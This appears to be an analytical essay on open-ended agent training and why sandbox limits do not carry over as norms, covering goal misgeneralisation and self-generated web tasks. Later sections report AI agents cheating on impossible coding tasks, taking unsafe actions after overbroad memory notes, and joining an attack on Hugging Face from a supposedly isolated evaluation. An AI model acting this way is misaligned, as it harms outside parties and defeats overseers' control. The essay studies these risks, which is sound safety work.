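*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) made the first major extension to XLand by adding "production rules", which can differ from task to task. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition is met, the objects in it disappear and others may replace them. Some tasks hide part or all of a rule, so the agent has to find out by experiment which objects to combine and which to keep apart.

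The new version, XLand 2.0, has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. The agent, AdA, makes several attempts at each task it is given. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can use what it has learned about the rules. AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of the generated test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as quickly as that of human players, though some of the humans complained of lag. AdA could not solve a few tasks that humans could, including one that required using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

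Production rules make more goals feasible. For example, an agent can hold a purple cube in a world that started without one if it finds two objects that combine to make it. But the goals are still built from predicates, as in the original XLand. The designers greatly varied the steps an agent must take to reach a goal but hardly changed the kinds of goals it can be given.

Bauer and colleagues also tested whether more tasks produce better agents. Agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents of the same size trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million. When they kept the number of tasks the same and varied their complexity, they found that simple environments can limit how much an agent gains from a larger neural network. They suggest that settings with no upper limit on complexity, such as worlds with many agents, may therefore be particularly important.

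### Asking a model what is interesting

With a larger vocabulary, most of the possible tasks are pointless. XLand's filter and the Little-Zoo agent both favour tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, but those tasks may not be worth learning. For example, an agent could practise kicking a ball to slightly different spots for years and keep making progress.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) address this in *OMNI* by asking a language model which tasks are interesting. They argue that nobody has defined "interesting" precisely, but that a model trained on large amounts of human writing has learned roughly what people mean by it. Agents that practised tasks that were both learnable and interesting did better than agents whose tasks were chosen uniformly at random or by learning progress alone. *OMNI* still selected its tasks from a narrow range of environments.

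Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), removes most of that restriction by having a language model write the environments. It starts with three tasks described in words. A language model reads some of the earlier tasks, including failed ones, and proposes a new task that should be interesting and learnable. A second model call turns the description into a Python program that sets up the scene, moves things in it, gives rewards and determines when an episode ends. For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the program has to build the bridge, move the segments and detect when the agent falls off.

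Another call compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. A reinforcement learning agent then trains on the task. If the agent fails, the model can rewrite the program, for example with fewer obstacles or a different reward. After a set number of failures, the task goes into the archive marked as failed, and the model can take it into account when proposing later tasks.

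In one run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped training and assumed that the agent would succeed at every task the model proposed. The tasks ranged from kicking a ball at a moving target to delivering objects and crossing platforms. Many included buttons, levers or moving obstacles, though none of the original three tasks had moving parts. Without training, the run can't show which of these tasks an agent could learn.

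Five shorter runs included training. In the one the paper describes in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks about crossing platforms left out the pushing. When another agent failed on an obstacle course, the model produced a version with fewer obstacles.

OMNI-EPIC starts with a goal and has a model write a world to fit it, reversing the usual order. Voyager worked in Minecraft, an existing world where a proposed goal might not be feasible. In OMNI-EPIC, if a goal requires a lever, the model can write one. The environment therefore rules out far fewer goals, and those that fail mostly do so because the program is faulty or the agent can't learn the task.

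The tasks are still restricted because all the programs use one physics simulator, PyBullet, and the agent in these experiments is a simulated R2-D2 robot that can only move forward or back, turn, jump or do nothing. PyBullet simulates objects and forces, but a task about persuading someone would need a simulated person.

OMNI-EPIC also lacks XLand's exact test of success. In XLand, "near" always means at most a metre apart. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model writes a separate checking function for each task, so each function needs its own definition of success, such as what counts as delivering a package. Faldor and colleagues also tried using models that process images to check success, but these were too inaccurate. In a study with 50 participants, human judgements agreed with the written functions 72.7% of the time.

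### Worlds without a list of parts

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a version of Gemini that watches the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements, as a human player would, so it doesn't need a special interface for each world. The SIMA Team (2025) trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments, mostly with recordings of people playing, and then tested it in games it had not trained on, including Minecraft and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. SIMA 2 came much closer to human performance than its predecessor, which could follow only short instructions.

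After this training, SIMA 2 can continue to learn without human demonstrations. One Gemini model generates a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt to provide a reward. The agent learns from these scored attempts, and it acquired new skills this way in environments it had not seen before.

Some of those environments came from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. Genie 3 updates the view on the screen in real time as the player presses keys. The SIMA Team used it to create photorealistic natural and urban scenes, and SIMA 2 acted and improved in them.

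XLand's designers had to specify every shape, colour and relation in advance. Genie 3 worlds have no such list, so a task-setting model can propose any goal that seems to suit the scene, such as climbing a wall or following a pedestrian in a generated street.

This makes feasibility and success much less definite. In Minecraft, a door opens because a rule in the game lets it, whereas a door in a generated world opens if Genie 3 produces images of it opening. The generated world also has no list of objects and positions to check the result against, so a model has to judge success from what appears on the screen. The system can state far more goals than XLand can, but it is harder to tell which of them are feasible or have been achieved.

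### The case for richer worlds

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a general reason for wanting worlds like these. Edward Hughes also helped lead the work on AdA. As in the definition by Sigaud and colleagues, open-endedness depends on an observer, but here the observer tries to predict what the system will produce next. The paper sets two conditions:

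- **Novelty:** however much the observer has already seen, the system eventually produces things that are harder to predict than those before.
- **Learnability:** the observer's predictions improve with more experience of what the system has produced.

A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because watching it for longer doesn't help anyone predict the next image. A system in a bounded world may surprise an observer for a long time, but it isn't open-ended either, because the observer eventually learns everything the world allows and novelty runs out. Most human observers of XLand would reach that point long before an agent had tried 10<sup>18</sup> goals, because they would soon expect the next game to be another arrangement of spheres, cubes and floors.

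If open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, as Hughes and colleagues argue, then researchers who want to build such intelligence have to keep making their environments richer. Stooke and colleagues had already described their learning process as limited only by the agent's neural network and what the environment can express.

The argument is persuasive but limited, because a small vocabulary does not always mean a bounded world. Mathematicians keep finding new theorems from a fixed set of axioms, and few people would call them predictable. XLand's main experiments used small maps, two-minute episodes and goals with at most three options. With much larger worlds and more complicated goals, the same four relations might produce novelty for a very long time, but the agents would still have no way to state a goal about money or injury.

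Researchers could therefore make worlds deeper without adding more kinds of goal. But an agent that mastered such a world would know little about kitchens, websites or people. Most developers want agents that are useful outside games, so they have a practical reason to add more kinds of goal as well. The SIMA Team, for instance, hopes eventually to transfer what its agents learn to robots.

XLand's small vocabulary both limits novelty and keeps out harmful goals, so researchers who remove it to get more novelty also lose the protection. A richer world can still be a sandbox, since nobody gets hurt if SIMA 2 knocks over a simulated person in a Genie 3 street. But the agent has practised an action that could hurt people outside the simulation, using the same kind of keyboard and mouse controls that operate a real computer.

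Faldor and colleagues call a system "Darwin Complete" if it could generate any possible learning environment, and they acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC falls short because it relies on a single simulator. As a next step, they suggest letting the model write any code, including code that downloads, installs and modifies other simulators. This would weaken the sandbox because, although the agent would still train in simulation, the program that generates its goals would run arbitrary code and fetch software from the internet.

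## Why the restriction stays behind when the agent leaves

XLand has no money to waste and Minecraft has no inbox to empty, so agents in those worlds do neither, and nobody had to write a rule. If developers move such an agent, or reuse its design, somewhere with money and inboxes, there is a simple argument that the protection will not come along:

1. In the sandbox, a goal that would be harmful elsewhere either fails or succeeds without hurting anyone.
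2. The agent can learn from this that the goal fails, but not that anyone would object to it.
3. In the new environment the goal is feasible and can hurt someone, and nothing the agent learned in the sandbox counts against it.

Being unable to do something in a sandbox never teaches an agent that it should not do it. Designers could add simulated shopkeepers who punish theft, but then they would have written a rule against theft into the world.

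### "Cannot" and "should not"

The same distinction matters in law. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, separates rules, which state what people ought to do, from technical designs, which at their strictest determine only what people can do. One of his examples is the drone sighting that closed London's Gatwick Airport for two days in 2018. Some people called for a wider no-fly zone, and others for technology that would make it practically impossible to fly a drone near an airport. Experience alone would give a pilot who had only flown drones with such technology no reason to keep a drone without it away from a runway. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, asks whether human agency can flourish if technical controls increasingly replace legal rules.

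The two ideas also differ in formal logic. As *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) sets out, something impermissible may still happen, while something impossible does not. The fact that something is impossible in one world also does not imply that it is impermissible in another.

Everyday English uses "cannot" both for what is impossible and for what is forbidden. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how language models use words of obligation, lists "cannot" among the negative ones but notes that the same word can have different uses. Project Sid's prompt contained the sentence "You CANNOT BUILD", although Minecraft allows building. A model could read that as a fact about the game or as a ban, and only the ban would still apply in another game.

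An agent might still turn "cannot" into something like "should not" by learning to stay away from whatever always fails. The Little-Zoo agent does learn to avoid most impossible goals, because it prefers goals where its success rate is changing. Gaven and colleagues estimate this change, the absolute learning progress, as:

*ALP*(*g*) = |*C*<sub>now</sub>(*g*) − *C*<sub>earlier</sub>(*g*)|

Here *C* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at goal *g*. For an impossible goal, both predictions should be close to 0, so the agent rarely chooses it. If the environment then changes and the goal becomes feasible, one of the agent's random choices eventually succeeds. The prediction rises from 0 to, say, 0.2, and the agent stops avoiding the goal and starts practising it more often.

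Other methods also select goals by how achievable they are. The survey by Colas and colleagues describes systems that reward a goal-setting policy for choosing goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planning agent with an estimator that can reject targets the agent is unlikely to reach. A harmful goal that goes from impossible to merely difficult would pass both tests.

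An agent can accidentally carry some avoidance into a new world. For example, an agent that kept Voyager's failed-task list might keep avoiding the copper sword in a world that has one. But that restriction is just an outdated belief, which a single successful attempt would correct.

### One goal in a game and in a shop

A goal that an agent could already pursue in the sandbox can also change when the agent moves. Voyager's assigned goal, for example, is close to "collect as many different items as possible." An agent can pursue that goal in Minecraft or in an online shop with someone's payment card, but a sandbox provides five things that the shop does not.

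| What the sandbox supplies | In the game | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The next run starts with an empty inventory | Orders stand until someone cancels them or sends the parcels back |
| No bystanders | Nobody else needs the iron | The cardholder pays, and another customer may miss the last one in stock |
| Cheap failure | A bad attempt wastes some computing time | A bad attempt wastes money |
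| A complete list of objects | The game has a fixed table of item names | Sellers keep adding products, and a red mug and a blue mug may or may not count as different |
| Clear signs of success | The inventory shows what the player has | A full basket, a paid order and a delivered parcel could each count as "collected" |

In Minecraft, the sentence works well as a goal because new items require better tools and more exploration, so an agent that collects many of them has usually become good at the game. In the shop, the easiest way to collect many different items is to sort by price and order thousands of stickers. The agent would be following the sentence exactly, but the number of items would no longer measure anything its designers cared about.

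The losses also make each other worse. An agent that misunderstands "different" in a game can start again, but in the shop it may not discover the mistake until it has bought 40 mugs that someone else has to deal with.

### What a stated goal is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical account of this problem. Designers write a reward function with certain environments in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour there. The agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designers want, but evidence whose strength is limited by those environments. Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the reward the designers had in mind from the written reward and the environment it was written for.

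The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they would like:

*P*(written reward | true reward, *M*) ∝ exp(*βV*)

- *M* is the environment the designer had in mind.
- *V* is the average true reward that an agent would earn in *M* by following the written reward.
- *β* measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

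The item-collecting goal makes a small example. Let *n* be the number of different items and *m* the number of pounds spent, and suppose the true reward is *n* + *wm* for some unknown weight *w*. The designer was thinking of Minecraft and simply wrote *n*, which amounts to setting *w* to 0. Suppose the agent considers three weights equally likely at the start:

- *w* = 0: the designer doesn't care about money.
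- *w* = −1: each pound spent cancels out one item.
- *w* = 1: the designer wants the money spent, perhaps because a budget is about to expire.

In the game, *m* is always 0. If the agent collects 63 items, the true reward is 63 + *w* × 0 = 63, whatever *w* is. No other reward the designer could have written would make the agent spend money in Minecraft, so *w* would have no effect under those rewards either. All three weights therefore keep a probability of one third. The written goal is evidence that the designer wants items, but not of how much the designer cares about money.

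The agent then moves to the shop and compares two plans.

| Plan | *w* = 0 | *w* = −1 | *w* = 1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 500 items at £2 each | 500 | −500 | 1,500 | 500 | −500 |
| Order 12 free samples | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An agent that takes the written reward literally orders 500 items. An agent that maximises the average reward does the same, because the average ignores how uncertain the weight is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the plan with the best worst case, which here means the free samples.

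Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the agent then has to cross a map that also contains lava. When the agent had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped when the agent had to work from raw observations instead. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The agent then had to interpret the written reward through those labels, which made it harder to work out which rewards fitted the intended behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

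An agent this cautious avoids anything unfamiliar, even when it would be good, like the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. In the shop, a designer with an expiring budget would be annoyed to receive 12 free samples. The method also works only if the rewards the agent considers include one close to the true reward. In the shop, someone had to realise that money might matter before the agent could be unsure about it.

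Two later methods are meant to get better evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the designer to compare possible reward functions, choosing the questions that should reveal most. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combines the rewards. Either method could settle the question of money, but only if the environments used include a shop.

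The prompts in Voyager and its successors state a goal without recording which environment it was meant for, so a model that receives the same prompt in a shop has no particular reason to doubt the goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Inverse reward design needs a written reward to interpret. Many agents have only what they learned from being rewarded, and agents with two different goals can receive the same rewards throughout training.

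The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An algorithm generates each level from a seed number, so researchers can make as many as they like. The player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only thing that gives a reward.

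Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had always led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example.

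To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

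Agents went for the coin far more reliably when the researchers put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins placed only in the last fifth of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another approach, letting the agent keep learning on the new levels without any reward information there.

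The generator could produce any number of layouts, but it always put the coin at the end of the level, so more levels would not have prevented the original agents' failure. XLand has a similar weakness because its games, though enormous in number, vary only in ways its designers built in.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study how many levels need to separate the two goals. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do badly on the true goal by pursuing the wrong one. If the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most *α* reward per level on average. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may never correct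 the wrong goal.

In three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests, standard training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in two worlds and 1% in the third. CoinRun's 2% therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

Their remedy is an adversary that chooses training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on distinguishing levels, so the adversary selects more of them. They prove that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation, for any mix of the levels the adversary can choose from. Existing methods fall short of the ideal, but most did better than standard training. In the mouse's simplest maze, all of them worked even when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

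If *α* is zero, the adversary has no distinguishing levels to select, unless it can create them by editing ordinary ones. In ordinary sandboxes, *α* is zero for many goals that matter outside. For example, no Minecraft map can distinguish "collect items" from "collect items without wasting anyone's money". Developers could add a shop with realistic prices and an owner who objects, but they would first have to think of doing so.

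These results show only what can go wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere, but not that it will.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) look for patterns in what agents learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes, training most of the agents in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes not seen in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the cases held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which of the two the agent would more often reach first.

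Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object did not have. These were small networks in eight-by-eight mazes, so it is very uncertain whether larger systems work the same way. If they do, retraining an agent after it leaves a sandbox may not fully erase the goals it learned there.

Predicting what a given agent will prefer is also hard. Brown and Young's agents favoured shape over colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained on a yellow line usually favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line.

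### The open-ended reality gap

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) raises similar concerns about systems that keep inventing new problems and solutions. It distinguishes between what the experimenter hopes to get, the incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents the search produces. In ordinary machine learning, the experimenter usually turns the hope directly into an incentive. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more of a guess about what might lead to good results, so the agents are harder to control.

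Evolution, for example, favoured survival and reproduction and produced humans who get hungry. Hunger helped them survive when food was scarce, but it now contributes to obesity.

Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to come from agents that train in simulation and then fail in the real world. They called this the "open-ended reality gap". It is awkward to study directly, because researchers need a robot, a simulation of the robot and a physical copy of the simulated surroundings. If the system generates its own obstacle courses, someone has to build those by hand.

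They therefore suggest training agents with an open-ended system in a cruder simulator, then testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. For example, one could take POET, which evolves obstacle courses for agents to cross, and change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine. They acknowledge that this would not fully represent a move to the real world.

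The proposal is practical, but in that form it mainly tests skills. An agent that falls over when gravity gets stronger has lost an ability, but its goal hasn't changed. To test goals, researchers need to add something to the second simulator that was missing from the first, such as a pedestrian on the obstacle course. They could then see whether an agent that had never encountered a pedestrian would run into one, which more accurate physics would do little to reveal.

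In a sandbox, a system can learn which behaviours are bad by trying them all. Another of their proposals deals with the loss of this freedom to fail. They suggest a benchmark in which a system has to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

Ecoffet and colleagues assumed that agents would have to train in simulation because an open-ended search in the real world would take too many resources. That was reasonable in 2020, but pretrained language models have since greatly reduced the resources needed to start one. Developers now use these models to propose tasks on live websites and for robots in real buildings.

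An agent that has never run in a sandbox may still have a design that came from one. Anyone who copies Voyager's loop and prompts, for instance, also copies their lack of rules about harm, and has to notice which harms Minecraft used to prevent.

### What a language model brings with it

Language models, however, learn about harm outside the sandbox. They train on vast amounts of writing about what people want, forbid and regret, and their developers then usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Colas and colleagues used a language model in their kitchen agent partly so that its goals would be relevant to humans. An agent that uses a language model might leave a stranger's inbox alone even if it had only played Minecraft before.

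Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) present good evidence for this in *The Memory Trap*. They gave models simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments, in which the agent should first ask the user or run a check. With no memory of earlier sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without asking or checking less than 1% of the time, so they didn't need a sandbox to teach them to be careful.

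The same experiments show how easily an agent can lose that care. In an earlier session, each model did a low-stakes coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The model then wrote itself a note for future sessions. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as strong in everyday situations as in coding, even though all the chores involved code.

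Much of the trouble came from what the notes left out, so a user's remark about one chore became a general rule that the user does not want to be asked before the agent acts. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the original instruction. But better notes would not fully solve the problem, because the models took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs even with the full transcript of the earlier session.

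An agent could pick up the same habit in a sandbox, where acting first and checking later is often the right policy because everything resets. Liang and colleagues did not test this. In their study, users gave explicit permission, and both the chores and the high-stakes tasks were simulated. Still, the models were much more likely to apply the permission in new situations than to take account of the conditions that had made it sensible.

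This may affect some models less than others. In another experiment, memories of legitimately updating old software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from 29% to 74%, but barely changed Claude Fable 5's.

Values that come with the model therefore offer some protection, but good behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence of them, because an agent with few chances to do harm will look harmless whatever its values. Models also learn much of their refusal behaviour from conversations, so researchers have had to test separately whether it carries over to agents that control a browser.

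The same training that gives a language model its values also teaches it about the world outside the sandbox, including computers, networks, companies and tests, so it can form goals about all of them. XLand's agents, by contrast, have no way to state a goal about the computer that runs XLand.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

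These agents had assigned tasks and did not choose their goals freely, but the incident shows that a sandbox can limit an agent in two ways. Some goals are impossible because the thing they concern does not exist in the sandbox. Others are blocked only by a barrier, which a capable agent may get past. Many sandboxes have both kinds of limit. An agent cannot sort an inbox in Minecraft, for example, because the game has none, but the JavaScript programs that GPT-4 wrote for Voyager ran on an ordinary computer outside the game.

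## Agents that invent their own tasks on real websites

Voyager's pattern of proposing a task, attempting it and checking the result does not depend on Minecraft, and by 2024 researchers were using this pattern to train agents that operate a web browser. People want these agents to search shops, compare recipes and navigate documentation, but writing enough practice tasks by hand is slow and expensive. Unlike Voyager, the web systems train the model itself on its successful attempts.

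### Practice on live websites

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, describe an early system of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, receives the name of a website and one example of a task. It writes 25 more tasks that a typical user of the site might want done. Many repetitions produce a pool of 100,000 tasks for 13 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and BBC News.
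2. The agent draws a task from the pool and opens the website. It runs on LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, and sees a screenshot in which every link, button and text box has a number.
3. At each step, the agent writes down a short thought and chooses one of seven actions: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, open Google or give an answer. An attempt ends with an answer or after ten steps.
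4. Another call to Claude 3 Sonnet receives the task, the agent's answer and the last three screenshots, and returns a verdict of success or failure.
5. After 4,096 attempts, the agent trains by imitating the thoughts and actions from its successes. The next round begins with the improved agent.

The method works because models are better at proposing tasks and recognising success than at navigating a website. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, completed only 1.4% of the live test tasks as an agent. But when it proposed the tasks and checked for success in place of Claude, a LLaVA agent's success rate still rose from 14.9% to 21.7%.

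PAE's proposer writes the whole pool of tasks before practice starts, so it can't adjust them to what the agent has mastered. Voyager did use its past results to choose new tasks. The model being trained in PAE also doesn't set its own goals, so only the system as a whole counts as autotelic.

### What bounds the proposals

The proposer has to guess what a website offers when it is given only the site's name. This works for Amazon, which appears often in the model's training data. It works less well for OpenStreetMap, where the proposer suggested finding the cinema closest to an address in Chicago and listing its current showtimes. That task is impossible because the map has no showtimes. Zhou and colleagues found many other tasks that were impossible or too hard. When the proposer also received ten screenshots of each site, the trained agent's success rate on map tasks rose from 19.5% to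 21.7%.

PAE's prompt for live websites has nine rules, several of which resemble Voyager's. Tasks should be varied, people should always be able to complete them, and the shortest solution should take three to seven steps. PAE can propose only tasks that its checker can confirm from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, just as Voyager could propose only tasks that could be confirmed from a status report.

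None of the nine rules mentions harm. The most protective one excludes tasks that require signing in. Without an account, an agent can fill a basket in most online shops but usually can't pay for it, and it has no inbox, contacts or saved card.

Zhou and colleagues also trained agents on private copies of a forum and a shop, using a stricter prompt. It forbids any task that would modify the site, so the agent may draft a post but not publish it. The ban applies only on these copies, even though changes there would hurt nobody. The likely reason is that agents have an account on the copies, and anything they changed could interfere with later attempts.

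They also tried two other kinds of checker. One judged every step separately and was so lenient that the agent ended up worse than before it practised. The other wrote a small program to test each result, as OMNI-EPIC does, but the programs often required the agent to reach web addresses that didn't exist, which made most tasks impossible to pass. This is easier for OMNI-EPIC's model because it writes the world as well as the test.

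### How much the practice helped

Untrained LLaVA models completed almost no tasks, so Zhou and colleagues first had them imitate 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet. The table shows success rates after this imitation training and after further practice on self-generated tasks.

| Agent | 13 live websites | 85 other live websites | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller LLaVA, before practice | 14.9% | 9.1% | 18.0% |
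| Smaller LLaVA, after practice | 22.3% | 16.3% | 24.6% |
| Larger LLaVA, before practice | 22.2% | 16.1% | – |
| Larger LLaVA, after practice | 33.0% | 21.4% | – |

In the conference version, Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of around 50%, which matches the results on the 13 live websites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 50.5% of the same tasks without this training.

Claude 3 Sonnet judged both the practice and the live tests, so the agent might have learned partly to satisfy that judge. This is probably not the main explanation for the improvement, because the judge disagreed with people on only 8.6% of attempts, and the smaller agent also improved on the copies, where programs checked the results. The 85 other websites were not entirely new to the agents, because Claude's demonstrations came from the same sites. But the agents had not practised there, so their improvement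 shows that some of their skills carried over.

The live web also changed during the research. The test set originally had 643 tasks on 15 websites, but updates to two travel sites made their tasks infeasible, which left 557.

### Exploring a site before setting tasks

*Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the guessing by letting the agent explore the site first. The system, SAGE, starts with only the address of a homepage. The agent tries several links or buttons on each page it finds, and saves screenshots, text and a record of how the pages connect. The task generator then bases its proposals on what the site contains.

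SAGE also adjusts later tasks to the agent's results. If the agent keeps failing to find an apple pie recipe that takes under 30 minutes and has more than four stars and at least 50 likes, the generator can drop the star requirement. If the agent keeps succeeding at a task, the generator adds conditions or combines it with another task. SAGE thus uses failures to write easier tasks, whereas Voyager only listed its failed tasks as too hard.

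With the same base model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, SAGE completed 47.5% of the live tasks and PAE completed 40.8%. On private copies, the figures were 39.7% and 31.5%. SAGE's result on the copies fell to 35.5% when the task generator stopped adapting to the agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a related system, WebRL, that generates new tasks from failures, and warns that self-improving web agents can overfit to particular websites.

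Two parts of SAGE suit a sandbox better than the live web. During its first exploration, the agent clicks on things without a task, so a task filter has nothing to check. Later, it searches for solutions by trying several actions from the same page and comparing where they lead. This is harmless if the actions only open other pages, but going back does not cancel an order or unsend a message.

### One task each for 150,000 websites

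*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) used far more websites and did much less on each. Its system, InSTA, starts with the million most prominent sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, takes each site's address and outputs either one task or "N/A". This filtering took 14 hours on 16 graphics processors and left about 150,000 sites.

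Most of the eliminated sites were not necessarily harmful. The prompt also excludes sites that require an account, such as social media, and addresses meant for other programs. The model should skip any site it isn't sure is safe.

To test the filter, Trabucco and colleagues picked 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable sites by hand. The reported accuracy, precision and recall give these counts:

| Judge | Correct | Unsuitable sites accepted | Suitable sites rejected |
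|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 of 100 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 95 of 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 of 100 | 0 | 15 |
| One person | 75 of 100 | 8 | 17 |

The paper's headline accuracy of 97% is Gemini's, but Llama filtered the million sites. Llama made more mistakes, but in each one it rejected a safe site. The human figure of 75% comes from one person who saw only the addresses, so it is weak evidence of how well people would do if they could open the sites. The number of harmful sites that got through in practice also depends on how common such sites are and how closely they resemble the hand-picked ones.

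InSTA limits its tasks to finding information, with no purchases, comments or new accounts. Each site gets one task of at most ten actions, which takes about 30 seconds on average. Trabucco and colleagues set these limits because automated visits can affect other people, which was not a concern in Minecraft. The visits use up bandwidth and distort a shop's visitor statistics, which can influence its prices. They also suggest letting website owners set limits for agents in a standard file and offer practice areas with simulated data.

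The limit on the number of actions applies to the agent, but the ban on changing anything is an instruction to the proposer. The agent can use all of Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling browsers, including the functions for filling in and submitting forms, so it could submit one by mistake while looking for a phone number.

When people tried the proposed tasks on 100 test sites, they could complete 75% of Llama's and 89% of Gemini's, but only 54% of those written by other people. The human-written tasks fared especially badly on obscure sites. Across all 150,000 sites, a separate call to Llama rated the agent's success as certain in 16.7% of cases. Such verdicts matched human labels 93.1% of the time.

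In two comparisons on unfamiliar sites, agents trained on both the best of these attempts and human demonstrations chose the correct next step about 2.5 times as often as agents trained on human demonstrations alone. But the test cases also came from InSTA, which favours agents trained on its data. On the two established tests, adding InSTA's data to the full set of human demonstrations made little difference.

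### Copies between the game and the web

WebArena, the source of the copies that PAE and SAGE used, is a set of archived websites that researchers can run on their own machines. It includes a map, a forum, a shop, the shop's management system and GitLab (a site for sharing code). The original version has 812 hand-written tasks and programs that check the results. An agent can fill a basket in the realistic shop without affecting any actual store.

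*REAL* (Garg, Caples et al., 2025) uses replicas of 11 well-known services, including Gmail, Airbnb and Uber. Prices and dates never change, agents start signed in, and opening a particular URL clears the session. One task is to book a stay at a place in London where the user has stayed before and message the landlord about it. On live sites, PAE and InSTA instruct their task proposers to avoid tasks like this because they require an account.

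| | Private copy | Live website |
|---|---|---|
| Starting again | Developers can restore the original data | Only the browser starts afresh |
| Pages | Stay the same | Change without notice |
| Other people | None | Owners, sellers and other users |
| Bookings and messages | Possible, with pretend money and recipients | Often ruled out by the proposer's prompt |
| Checking success | A program can often read the site's data | Usually a model judges from what it can see |

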